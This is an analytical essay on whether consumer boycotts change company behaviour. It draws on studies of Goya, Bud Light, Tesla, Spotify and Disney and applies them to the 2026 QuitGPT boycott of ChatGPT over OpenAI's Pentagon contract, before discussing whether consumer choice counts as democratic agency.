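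Goya faced a boycott in 2020 over its CEO's political statements. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) describes a study of the shopping records of 33,486 households, adjusted for prices, holidays and the pandemic. Goya's sales rose by 56.4 per cent in heavily Republican counties, and about one in six of its customers in the first two weeks had never bought the brand before. Latino customers did not buy less. The boycott had only a small, temporary effect in heavily Democratic counties, according to INFORMS's *Political controversy triggered by Goya CEO's Political Statements in 2020 Sheds Light*.

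Only 7 per cent of American households regularly bought Goya products and so could boycott them, but anyone could buy a tin of beans to support the company. Protests against AI developers have the same imbalance, because few people have a subscription to cancel and almost anyone can buy one.

News coverage gave a misleading picture of Goya's sales. Only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott, in which supporters bought Goya products to counter the boycott. Robert Unanue, Goya's chief executive at the time, claimed that sales had risen by 1,000 per cent, which was no more reliable.

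Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, looked for the same pattern in 116 cases between 2011 and early 2022 in which companies took a stance on a controversial issue such as gun control or abortion. They used card payments covering about a fifth of American consumption, and inferred people's views from their donations to political groups and charities. When a quarter of consumers had heard about a stance, donors who opposed it spent 12 per cent less at the company over the next month, and donors who agreed with it spent 19 per cent more. The company's total revenue rose by about 3 per cent. The gap in spending between opponents and supporters narrowed but was still there a year later.

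Few stances attract that much attention, and in the median case only about 3 per cent of consumers had heard of the stance. If the response shrinks in proportion to awareness, as Conway and Boxell assume, even the donors who opposed the company cut their spending by only about 1.4 per cent. The companies also tended to take positions their customers already shared, which helps explain why they gained on average. A company that offends its main customers could do much worse.

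### Bud Light and Tesla

The boycott of Bud Light, an American beer, reduced sales far more than the boycott of Goya had. In April 2023 Bud Light ran a promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) reports that sales were 28 per cent lower over the next three months than in the same period of earlier years, and down 32 per cent in the last quarter of 2023. Bud Light's share of beer sales in American shops fell from more than 10 per cent in February 2023 to 6.5 per cent in early July 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

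A Bud Light drinker could easily switch to Coors Light or Miller Lite, which taste much the same. People also often drink beer with friends, who can see the brand, and researchers found that social drinkers were more likely to give up Bud Light than people who mostly drank in private. Shops later gave some of Bud Light's shelf space to other brands, so people who had never joined the boycott saw the beer less often.

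Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) points out that Bud Light also had no buycott to offset the boycott. Its owner, Anheuser-Busch, put the managers responsible for the campaign on leave and tried to calm its conservative critics, which angered some potential supporters.

Even so, regular customers did not abandon Bud Light altogether. The blog post *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026) summarises a study of household purchases by the economist Aljoscha Janssen. Regular Bud Light households cut their purchases by 34 to 37 per cent, or about 13 cans a month, and replaced roughly half of that with other beer. Some of the replacement beer may also have come from Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch, which sells Michelob Ultra, one of the most popular beers in the country.

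Tesla's losses built up more slowly. Elon Musk, its chief executive, bought Twitter in October 2022, later spent about 300 million dollars supporting Republican candidates, and then led President Trump's programme of government cuts. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared new car registrations in Democratic and Republican counties. Before the Twitter purchase, demand for Teslas had been growing faster in Democratic counties. Afterwards this reversed, while sales of other electric and hybrid cars in Democratic counties kept growing.

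The size of the reversal suggests that Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million American sales by April 2025, while it actually sold about 1.5 million cars. Rivals' electric and hybrid cars gained almost one sale for every one Tesla lost. The estimate assumes that Musk's politics did not affect how many Teslas Republicans bought, and that rivals' new models did not appeal especially to Democrats. It also includes everyone put off by Musk, whether or not they thought of themselves as boycotting Tesla.

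European sales fell steeply too. Jing Daily's *Tesla registrations in Europe plunge 27% in 2025* (2026) reports a 37.9 per cent fall within the European Union. These figures do not separate the effect of anger at Musk from that of competition, particularly from the Chinese carmaker BYD. Self Driving Cars 360 reports signs of recovery in several European countries in 2026.

Tesla responded partly by introducing cheaper, basic versions of its two main models in October 2025 to revive sales, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk promised a major rebound for Tesla in 2025* (2026). Musk had announced in April that he would spend much less time on his government work, but his temporary appointment was due to end soon anyway. Tesla's customers therefore imposed a large cost on the company without clearly causing the change many of them wanted.

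### Share prices

Investors can react before a company has counted its lost sales. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined newspaper reports of protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual price movement and the movement expected from the rest of the market.

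Protests tended to lower the target company's share price, usually by no more than about 1 per cent. The price fell more when newspapers gave the protest more coverage and when the protest concerned workers or consumers, whom a company cannot easily do without. It fell less when the press had already written a lot about the company, probably because investors had other information to weigh against the protesters' claims. A 1 per cent fall is small compared with a share's ordinary movements over a month, but it takes 1 billion dollars off the value of a company worth 100 billion.

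Share prices have fallen further after some individual boycotts. Good Morning America reported that shares in Bud Light's parent company fell by about 11 per cent in the first weeks of the boycott. They had recovered most of the loss by the end of 2023. Tesla's shares rose by about 11 per cent in 2025 even as its sales fell, because investors were optimistic about its robots.

The Spotify boycott shows that investors and journalists can misjudge how customers will react. It began when the singer Neil Young withdrew his music in protest at false claims about Covid-19 on Joe Rogan's podcast, which Spotify hosted. The company lost more than 2 billion dollars in market value, and the press largely blamed the controversy. *Rejoinder* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) examined card payments by a panel of 1.56 million Americans and found that the number of paying subscribers grew as fast in the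 eight weeks after the controversy as it had before.

Many Spotify subscribers had good reason to stay because they had spent years building playlists that they could not easily take to a rival. The study does not cover users of the free version, who may have listened less. But the outcry was also short, and Twitter posts about boycotting Spotify had almost stopped within two weeks, as they had for Goya.

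### When companies give way

Companies sometimes make concessions even when few customers leave. King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined boycotts that American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and found that roughly a quarter of the targeted companies conceded something. Concessions were more likely when the boycott received more press coverage, and this effect was stronger for companies whose reputation or sales had already been declining.

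King argues that managers give way mainly to stop the bad publicity. A company with a strong reputation can wait for the press to lose interest, while one that has recently slipped in the rankings may fear that more criticism will do lasting damage. This evidence comes from comparing companies, so it cannot rule out other causes. For example, a company with falling sales might have changed its policy anyway.

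A company can also respond to a boycott with publicity of its own. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts from the same period and found that companies issued more announcements about their good works, such as donations or environmental programmes, after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott attracted more press coverage and when the company had a better reputation. An AI developer could similarly announce a grant for safety research while keeping the policy that customers had objected to.

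### WhatsApp and Disney

In two protests against digital services, users faced a choice closer to an AI subscriber's. In January 2021, the messaging service WhatsApp told its users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access to their accounts. Many believed it would start sharing their private messages with its owner, Facebook. WhatsApp replied that messages between friends would remain encrypted and that the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses.

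Millions of people installed Signal, a rival to WhatsApp run by a non-profit foundation, after Musk and others recommended it. Telegram, another rival, gained 25 million users in three days. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting its terms to May. It later dropped its plan to restrict the accounts of people who refused, but it kept the terms.

Most users did not stay away from WhatsApp, which had about 2 billion users in 2020 and more than 3 billion by 2025, while Signal had only tens of millions. Many people had installed Signal without deleting WhatsApp, because a messaging service is useful only to people whose friends and relatives also use it. AI subscribers do not have this problem, since Claude works just as well for someone whose friends all use ChatGPT.

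On 17 September 2025, Disney's television network ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's talk show over his remarks about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. The head of the American broadcasting regulator had just threatened action against the network. Viewers who thought the network had given in to political pressure began cancelling their subscriptions to Disney's streaming services, Disney+ and Hulu, in protest.

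Disney announced on 22 September that the show would return the next day. The research firm Antenna later estimated that 8 per cent of American Disney+ subscribers cancelled in September, up from 4 per cent in August. The share at Hulu rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Disney also announced a price rise in September, which may have caused some of the cancellations.

Disney was also under pressure from hundreds of actors and other entertainers, who signed an open letter, and from unions, which protested. Disney could see how many subscribers cancelled each day, but it has not said how much this mattered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the show would have returned as quickly without the cancellations.

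Disney's published figures show no lasting damage. Disney+ had 131.6 million subscribers worldwide at the end of September, 3.8 million more than three months earlier. Growth elsewhere could have masked losses in the United States, and Disney then stopped publishing subscriber numbers. The people who cancelled had also got what they wanted, so they had little reason to stay away.

### What makes a boycott more likely to work

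Disney's critics wanted it to put one programme back on the air. Disney could do this within a day, and everyone could see whether it had. OpenAI was in a similar position when subscribers demanded the return of GPT-4o, and it gave way just as fast. Both companies were asked to restore something they had recently withdrawn, which is usually cheaper than building something new.

Tesla's critics did not agree on a demand. Some wanted Musk to leave the government, others wanted him to leave Tesla, and many did not want to give him money. A company facing such mixed demands cannot be sure that any concession would bring its customers back. AI users create the same difficulty when they ask a developer to "take safety seriously". They would do better to ask it to restore a particular safeguard or publish a specific test by a certain date.

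A company can lose customers by agreeing to a boycott's demand. Anheuser-Busch could not satisfy conservatives without offending people on the other side. An AI developer that loosens or tightens its rules on sexual content will similarly please some users and annoy others. A demand to protect its models better from theft would divide users less, although it might cost more to meet.

A boycott is easier to join when the product has a close substitute. Bud Light drinkers could switch to beers that tasted nearly the same, but Goya's customers had trouble replacing its Adobo seasoning, and Spotify's would have lost their playlists by leaving. AI assistants are more like beer, since many subscribers are nearly indifferent between two of them. But people usually use chatbots in private, so they face less social pressure to give one up than Bud Light drinkers did.

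Targeting a single company helps because its customers can switch to rivals, and its managers cannot count on those rivals to share the losses. It also gives journalists a simpler story. Press coverage draws customers into the boycott and worries managers, and King's results suggest that it matters most when the company's reputation is already declining. Protesters have little control over that decline, but they can time a boycott to coincide with it.

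These are reasons to expect a boycott to have a better chance of success, but no study has tested them all together. Most come from comparing a few prominent cases that differed in many other ways.

### The boycotts that researchers miss

People remember the Bud Light boycott partly because it was so unusual. Researchers who study only famous boycotts will overestimate what an ordinary one achieves. Suppose activists call for 1,000 boycotts and newspapers report 100 of them. If 25 of the reported boycotts and 9 of the other 900 make the company concede, the success rate is 25 per cent among reported boycotts but 3.4 per cent overall.

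King's samples have this problem because they come from national newspapers. Success may also have caused some of the coverage, since journalists have more reason to write about a boycott once a large company has given in. In that case, the link between coverage and concessions would overstate how much publicity helps.

Conway and Boxell reduced the bias toward well-known cases by looking systematically for sudden increases in news stories and Google searches about the 10,000 largest American companies. They found many cases that few people remember, though their method still left out stances that attracted no attention. Their results suggest that most such controversies change a company's revenue very little.

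Lists of boycotts can also understate the power of customers, because they omit cases where the threat of losing customers influenced a company without a boycott. A company may change a policy after a private warning from a large customer or a campaign group, before anyone announces a boycott. It may also avoid an unpopular decision after seeing what happened to a competitor.

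## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT and the move to Claude

The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT began as a protest over political donations. It grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI took over military work that Anthropic had lost by insisting on limits on how the armed forces could use its models.

### QuitGPT before the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, public records revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists responded with QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The campaign also objected to the immigration agency ICE using a tool built on OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants.

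Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026) reported that the campaign was already spreading across social media in mid-February. By the organisers' count, more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel or said they already had. The marketing expert Scott Galloway and the journalist Kara Swisher were promoting a wider campaign, "Resist and Unsubscribe", against technology companies that worked with ICE.

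These complaints had little to do with how carefully OpenAI tested or released its models. They also gave the company no obvious way to win customers back, since Brockman could not undo a donation. A 2024 boycott proposal had instead used a conditional pledge with named demands.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to 200 million dollars, and until shortly before the dispute it was the only leading developer approved to work on classified military systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security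 risk. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the government's final offer.

Trump responded the next day, a Friday, by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do business with it. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argues that no law authorised so broad a ban. Some defence contractors nevertheless began moving to other suppliers.

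Within hours, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract protected Anthropic's two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Many users did not believe this. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

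### The weekend of 28 February

Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. New downloads fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and a further 5 per cent on Sunday. Claude's downloads rose by 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports these figures and adds that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 per cent on Saturday, then doubled on Sunday.

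Most of Claude's rise on Friday came before OpenAI announced its contract that night. People who downloaded Claude before the announcement were probably responding to Anthropic's refusal or the publicity around it, so the buycott of Claude seems to have started slightly before the larger boycott of ChatGPT.

Analytics firms estimate downloads from partial data, and they disagreed about which app was ahead. Appfigures estimated that Claude's downloads rose 88 per cent on Saturday and passed ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time. Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT stayed ahead all weekend.

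Sensor Tower also did not publish the baseline for the 295 per cent increase. Suppose 50,000 of ChatGPT's 100 million American app users normally delete it each day. An increase of 295 per cent would mean another 147,500 deletions, or about 0.15 per cent of those users. Some people who deleted the app may also have kept paying, because deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

### How many people joined

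QuitGPT's own figures grew quickly, but the actions they included also changed. Farrant, in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported that more than 1.5 million people had taken action by cancelling, sharing boycott messages or signing up on the campaign's website. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that within about a week the website put the total at 2.5 million, including 1.5 million people who had cancelled paid subscriptions. A later article, *Raving Against the Machine*, credits the movement with more than four million cancellations.

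No outside source confirms any of these totals. If 1.5 million people had cancelled 20-dollar plans that they would otherwise have kept for a year, OpenAI would have lost 360 million dollars. That is almost twice the maximum value of the Pentagon contract and 2.7 per cent of the 13.1 billion dollars that OpenAI reportedly earned in 2025. But the card-payment study found that only 2.4 per cent of American consumers, or roughly 6 million adults, were paying OpenAI in April. If the 1.5 million were all American, about a fifth of OpenAI's paying customers there would have left within weeks. The claim is possible, since the campaign also had supporters abroad, but it needs better evidence than the organisers' own count.

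### ChatGPT was already losing ground

ChatGPT's share of daily users had been falling for months before the dispute. Apptopia's estimates for the leading chatbot apps in the United States appear in Nolan's *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026) and in the March and May editions of Apptopia's regular brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

| Share of daily US app users | August 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
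|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57% | 45.3% | 42% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | about 13% | 25.2% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Claude | – | 1.5% | nearly 4% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by 15 percentage points in the six months to February, or 2.5 points a month. It fell another 3.9 points in the next two months, or just under 2 points a month. The decline did not speed up after the boycott began, although it might have slowed more without the boycott.

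The app that gained the most share did change. Until January this was Gemini, which had a new model, a popular image generator and a place in Google's other products. After that, Gemini's share stayed level and Claude's grew more than eightfold. Between January and April, Claude gained 11.6 percentage points while ChatGPT lost 7.2, so at least 4.4 points of Claude's gain must have come from other apps. Some of Claude's new users may never have used ChatGPT.

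Claude's growth in those months also had commercial causes. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 in February and ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 131st in Apple's App Store at the end of January and 42nd just before the Super Bowl advertisements came out. It then entered the top ten and stayed there until the dispute, when it reached first place.

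In March, Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to a better product and paid download campaigns, and less to support for Anthropic's stand against the government. The firm pointed out that the proportion of users who stopped using Claude's app had fallen from 55 per cent in August to 36 per cent in February, which a burst of sympathy could not explain. But Apptopia wrote this before most of the growth. Claude's share rose by about 2.5 percentage points in February and by another 9 in March and April, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

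The dispute clearly caused much of the weekend surge, because neither an advertisement earlier that month nor a new Claude model would have made so many people delete ChatGPT and give it one star on the same Saturday. How much the dispute added to Claude's growth over the next two months is unknown.

### After the surge

Unlike Apptopia, the web analytics company Statcounter counts how often people click from a chatbot's answer to another website. Claude's share of these referrals was 0.92 per cent in January, peaked at 3.6 per cent in one week in mid-March, and averaged 2.66 per cent in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). Statcounter's chief executive, Aodhan Cullen, called this a useful case study of how people adopt a product because of the news, and said some decline was to be expected.

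*Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Claude's share of referrals was back to 0.95 per cent by September, almost exactly its level at the start of the year, and that ChatGPT's share had recovered to 80.48 per cent from a low of 76.85 per cent in April.

Other autumn figures also put ChatGPT far ahead, but they differ on the size of its lead. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Graphite that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of all web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026, with no large drop in the spring, and then grew to a record 61 billion a month. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.4 per cent of web traffic and describes Gemini and Claude as closing the gap. Both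 estimates use data from the same firm, Similarweb, so much of the difference must come from what each one counts.

Claude has done best among people who pay. Moore reports that in August ChatGPT had 14 times as many monthly mobile users as Claude, but only three times as many paying subscribers in the United States. Claude had also overtaken Gemini in American subscribers earlier in the year. The referral figures probably understate Claude's use, because a programmer who asks it to write code has little reason to click through to other websites. The people who tried Claude out of curiosity in March may have left, while a smaller group stayed and subscribed.

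### What a convincing estimate would need

To isolate the boycott's effect, researchers would need to know what ChatGPT's users would have done without it. They could compare places where many people heard about the Pentagon contract with places where few did, as economists compared Democratic and Republican counties to study Tesla's losses. The estimate would be

effect = change where many heard − change where few heard

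Suppose OpenAI loses 9 per cent of its subscribers in March in the first group of places and 6 per cent in the second. A new Claude model or a national advertisement should affect both groups, so the boycott would account for the difference of 3 percentage points. This inference holds only if subscriptions had been changing at the same rate in both groups before the dispute, which researchers could check with data from the autumn.

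Researchers would also need to follow individual customers. If someone stops paying OpenAI on 1 March and starts paying Anthropic on 2 March, the reason may well be the contract. If the person was already paying for both in January, the reason is harder to tell. The card-payment records used to study retention include the dates, regions and customers needed for this comparison, but only until April, so they cannot show how many people later went back to OpenAI. OpenAI's records would show this.

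### What OpenAI changed in its contract

On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced that it had agreed additional terms with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains parts of the original contract and the additions, though not the whole text. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

| | Terms published on 28 February | Terms after 2 March |
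|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data on sale from brokers | No mention | The ban on surveillance includes buying or using it |
| Work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Must follow existing law | Needs a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | No change |

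The second row matters most because data brokers sell records of where people go, which websites they visit and how they spend their money, and the government can buy these without a warrant. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the original contract restricted only "private information", which would have let the government analyse purchased records with OpenAI's models. Using AI to combine millions of these records is one of the main ways mass surveillance could be legal.

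The new wording still has gaps. It forbids only intentional or deliberate surveillance, and American intelligence agencies have long collected Americans' communications incidentally while officially targeting foreigners. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, thought the new language was better but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". OpenAI says the department affirmed that the NSA is excluded, but the exclusion appears in neither of the two clauses OpenAI published. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's changing explanations that week only raised more questions.

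Enforcement is weak too. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy is to end the contract. Duffy points out that Anthropic also believed it was free to walk away, but the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business.

The protest led to no change in the published contract on weapons, which were half of Anthropic's objection. OpenAI argues that no change was necessary because it runs the models only in the cloud, under its own safety controls, and not on devices such as drones. But the contract still allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept.

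### Whose pressure worked

OpenAI could see cancellations and uninstalls on Saturday and Sunday, and it changed the contract on Monday. The timing fits the theory that customers forced the change, but several other groups were pressing the company during the same three days.

OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff. Replacing a leading researcher may take a company years, compared with days for a subscriber. Townhall reported that almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter about the dispute. In an internal post to employees, which he later shared on X, Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported that he had planned a company-wide meeting for that Tuesday.

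Critics on social media and in the press explained what was missing from the contract, such as any mention of data brokers. OpenAI could not have learned this from uninstalls alone. Altman spent part of the weekend on X answering questions about the deal, which thousands of people had sent him. TechRadar quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that over the weekend it had become clear that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible.

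Legislators seem to have mattered less. Four senators from both parties wrote to Anthropic and the Pentagon asking them to keep negotiating, but that was before OpenAI announced its deal. The Pentagon had little reason to resist the change. One official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, so the department could accept the language without admitting a concession.

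Most likely, customers made the criticism more urgent, while employees and outside critics determined what OpenAI did about it. Lost revenue alone can hardly have been decisive, because on the Monday most subscribers who had cancelled were still in a month they had already paid for, and nobody could know how many would come back.

### Which safety behaviour customers rewarded

Anthropic had given up a contract worth up to 200 million dollars to keep a limit on how its models could be used, and people who moved to Claude that weekend rewarded it for doing so. A developer would need about 833,000 new subscribers at 20 dollars a month to bring in that much in a year, so even a large buycott might only replace the contract and not make up for any business lost through the supply-chain designation.

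Users who switched to Claude were not rewarding more testing or slower releases. In February, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. For anyone worried about catastrophic risk, this step away from caution was arguably the more important decision. Claude's downloads climbed throughout the month, and none of the published figures shows a loss of users after the revision.

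Differences between the two decisions help explain the reaction. The Pentagon dispute involved a deadline, a president who insulted the company, and a rival that took the contract the same night. The policy revision changed a long technical document, and customers who objected had no obvious developer to switch to, because the other leading companies had also weakened their commitments to pause.

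Some customers may also have left ChatGPT to avoid supporting military AI without realising that Anthropic already supplied it. Amodei said the company strongly preferred to keep working with the military, with its two exceptions, and the armed forces used Anthropic's tools when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran that weekend. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because it considered current models too unreliable to control them. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, accused Amodei of causing the problem by exaggerating what the technology could do.

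### Supporters and sceptics

The historian Rutger Bregman made the case for the boycott in a March article for the Irish Examiner, *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, targeted only the city's buses in 1955 instead of fighting every form of segregation at once. Cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and the alternatives are as good, he says, whereas quitting Facebook means losing old photographs and contacts. He also thinks OpenAI is unusually vulnerable because it loses money and investors watch its subscriber numbers closely.

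These are sound reasons to expect many people to join, but weaker reasons to expect a particular result, because the campaign combined objections to Brockman's donations, ICE, lobbying against state AI laws and the Pentagon contract. Bregman also cites the fall in ChatGPT's market share from 69 to 45 per cent as evidence of weakness, but the fall happened before the boycott grew large, and much of the lost share went to Google.

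The MediaPost writer had joined the boycott but doubted that it would work, arguing that most consumers neither understand AI products well nor know where else to go. The writer compared cancelling one 20-dollar subscription to sending the chief executive a cranky letter, and predicted that Altman would almost certainly not listen. That prediction was too pessimistic, at least about surveillance, since OpenAI had already changed the contract. But Amodei was reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon again within days, so the contrast that had drawn people to Claude might not have lasted.

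The movement continued after news coverage of the contract faded. In June, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as led by young people and concerned more generally with OpenAI's power and ambitions, as the company considered selling shares to the public. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users that month, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026).

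### A boycott of all generative AI

On 9 September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI instead of one company. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that the leading developers are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for the risks. He quotes an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

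Marcus fears lesser catastrophes, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on vital infrastructure, rather than extinction. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are too unreliable for the power people give them. He wants developers to stop building, or at least stop deploying, AI that nobody can trust to follow instructions, and to cut off its access to the internet. He says the boycott could end once developers had "their house in order". He would prefer government action and regards a boycott as a last resort. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that the United States should make a deal with it.

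This proposal suits the many people who think every developer is moving too fast. It also spares customers the difficult task of working out which developer is safest.

But a general boycott gives up the main advantage that Bregman saw in QuitGPT, because people who rely on an assistant at work would have no close substitute. It also treats careful and careless developers alike. If the boycott continued until the whole industry had improved, a company that spent heavily on making its models reliable would get no customers back until its rivals improved too. Organisers could fix this by ending the boycott for each developer once it met a published standard, although they would need a way to check who had met it.

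Total use had not fallen by the end of that month. The six chatbots that Graphite tracks had 76 billion sessions in September, 37 per cent more than a year earlier. Three weeks is too short to judge a boycott, but its organisers would have to offset that growth before they could reduce total use.

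## Whether informed choice among products is democratic agency

Most of the people whom AI affects cannot vote in the United States, where the largest developers have their headquarters, and nobody elected the executives who decide when to release a model. But customers in many countries can cancel a subscription. Some people therefore see choosing an AI product as a way to take part in decisions about the technology. Their argument runs as follows:

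1. People whom a powerful industry affects should have a say in what it does.
2. Purchases influence what the industry does.
3. An informed purchase expresses a judgement about a company's conduct.
4. So informed purchasing is one way to have a say in what the industry does.

The second premise is sometimes true, since subscribers got GPT-4o back within a day. But even if all three premises hold, they show only that buyers have influence, which need not be democratic. For example, a rich person who bribes officials to spend more on healthcare for the poor has influence too. Whether informed purchasing is democratic agency depends on who can take part, how equally, and whether they have to give reasons to anyone else.

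### From consumer sovereignty to political consumerism

The economist William Hutt popularised the term "consumer sovereignty" in the 1930s for the idea that buyers ultimately decide what firms produce. If people buy more tea and less coffee, firms move land and workers from coffee to tea without anyone giving an order. Free-market writers sometimes compare this favourably with elections. *Say What You Will about Markets, They Give You a Genuine Say*, an article in The Daily Economy, calls voting a skimpy way to express one's values and describes a person's say in the market as "always real and effective".

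Consumer sovereignty supports the second premise but not the third. Someone who subscribes to Claude because it writes better code rewards Anthropic for good code, without judging how Anthropic tests its models.

The political scientists Michele Micheletti and Dietlind Stolle have studied political consumerism, in which buyers judge the company. Micheletti called this "individualized collective action", because people pursue a shared aim through separate purchases and need not join an organisation. As Matsuo (2023) explains, part of the appeal is that companies operate across borders while each government's rules stop at its own. Consumers might fill some of that gap.

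Hot or Cool's *Boycotts and buycotts* reports that surveys since the 1970s have consistently ranked political consumerism among the leading forms of individual participation in industrialised democracies, after voting. The practice is also old. American colonists refused to buy tea and other British goods, which was one of the few forms of pressure they had because they had no vote in the parliament that taxed them. Balsiger's *Embedding "Political Consumerism"* (2013) questions its supposed novelty and how the theory of political consumerism connects individual purchases with organised campaigns.

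### Buchanan's comparison of voting and buying

The economist James Buchanan thought the slogan "one dollar, one vote" obscured most of the differences between buying and voting. He compared the two from the chooser's point of view in *Vote et marché* (1954), the French version of an article on individual choice.

Buyers know what they will get, whereas voters cannot know which side will win. But when a purchase is meant to have a political effect, that effect is as uncertain as the result of a vote, and the buyer also has to pay. Someone who subscribes to Claude to make OpenAI restore a safeguard is certain to get Claude, but has no idea whether OpenAI will restore the safeguard.

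Buyers can also divide their money, while a voter has to give a whole vote to one side. An AI user can pay for two assistants or move half their work to a rival. As a result, minorities do better in markets. Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market* presents a related objection from the legal theorist Bruno Leoni, that majority rule treats 51 voters out of 100 as if they were everybody and the other 49 as if they were nobody. In a shop, the 49 can buy something else. Buchanan added, though, that a minority won't get what it wants if it is too small to cover the cost of producing it.

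These advantages carry over to some kinds of AI safety. If a tenth of subscribers want an assistant that is stricter with teenagers, a developer can sell them one while everyone else keeps a looser version. But those subscribers cannot, by choosing a different product, ensure that no developer releases a model that helps people make viruses. Such a release would affect everybody, so the careful minority has to live with what the majority's money supports, just as losing voters have to live with the majority's choice.

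Buchanan expected buyers to weigh costs more carefully than voters, because a buyer bears the whole cost of a decision while a voter shares responsibility with everyone else. But buyers mostly weigh their own costs and leave out externalities such as fraud against strangers. Voters can also abstain, which Buchanan thought buyers could not do. Subscribers who have forgotten they are paying come close to abstaining, but their money still counts in the company's favour.

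People may also apply different standards when they vote and when they shop. Buchanan thought that voters are more likely to consult their values because they know they are choosing for a group, while shoppers follow their tastes. A man might vote for prohibition and still visit his bootlegger without feeling inconsistent. Buchanan made an exception for consumers' strikes, in which buyers do think about the wider effects of their purchases. People who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract fit that exception.

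The last difference is that voters have equal power and buyers do not. Each voter has one vote, but a person on OpenAI's 200-dollar plan brings in as much money as ten people on the 20-dollar plan, and an organisation that spends 100,000 dollars a year brings in as much as 417 people on the 20-dollar plan. Buchanan replied that society could redistribute income first and then let people choose through the market. A government could, for instance, give every adult a voucher for an AI subscription. But he accepted that the decision to redistribute has to be made by voting rather than through the market.

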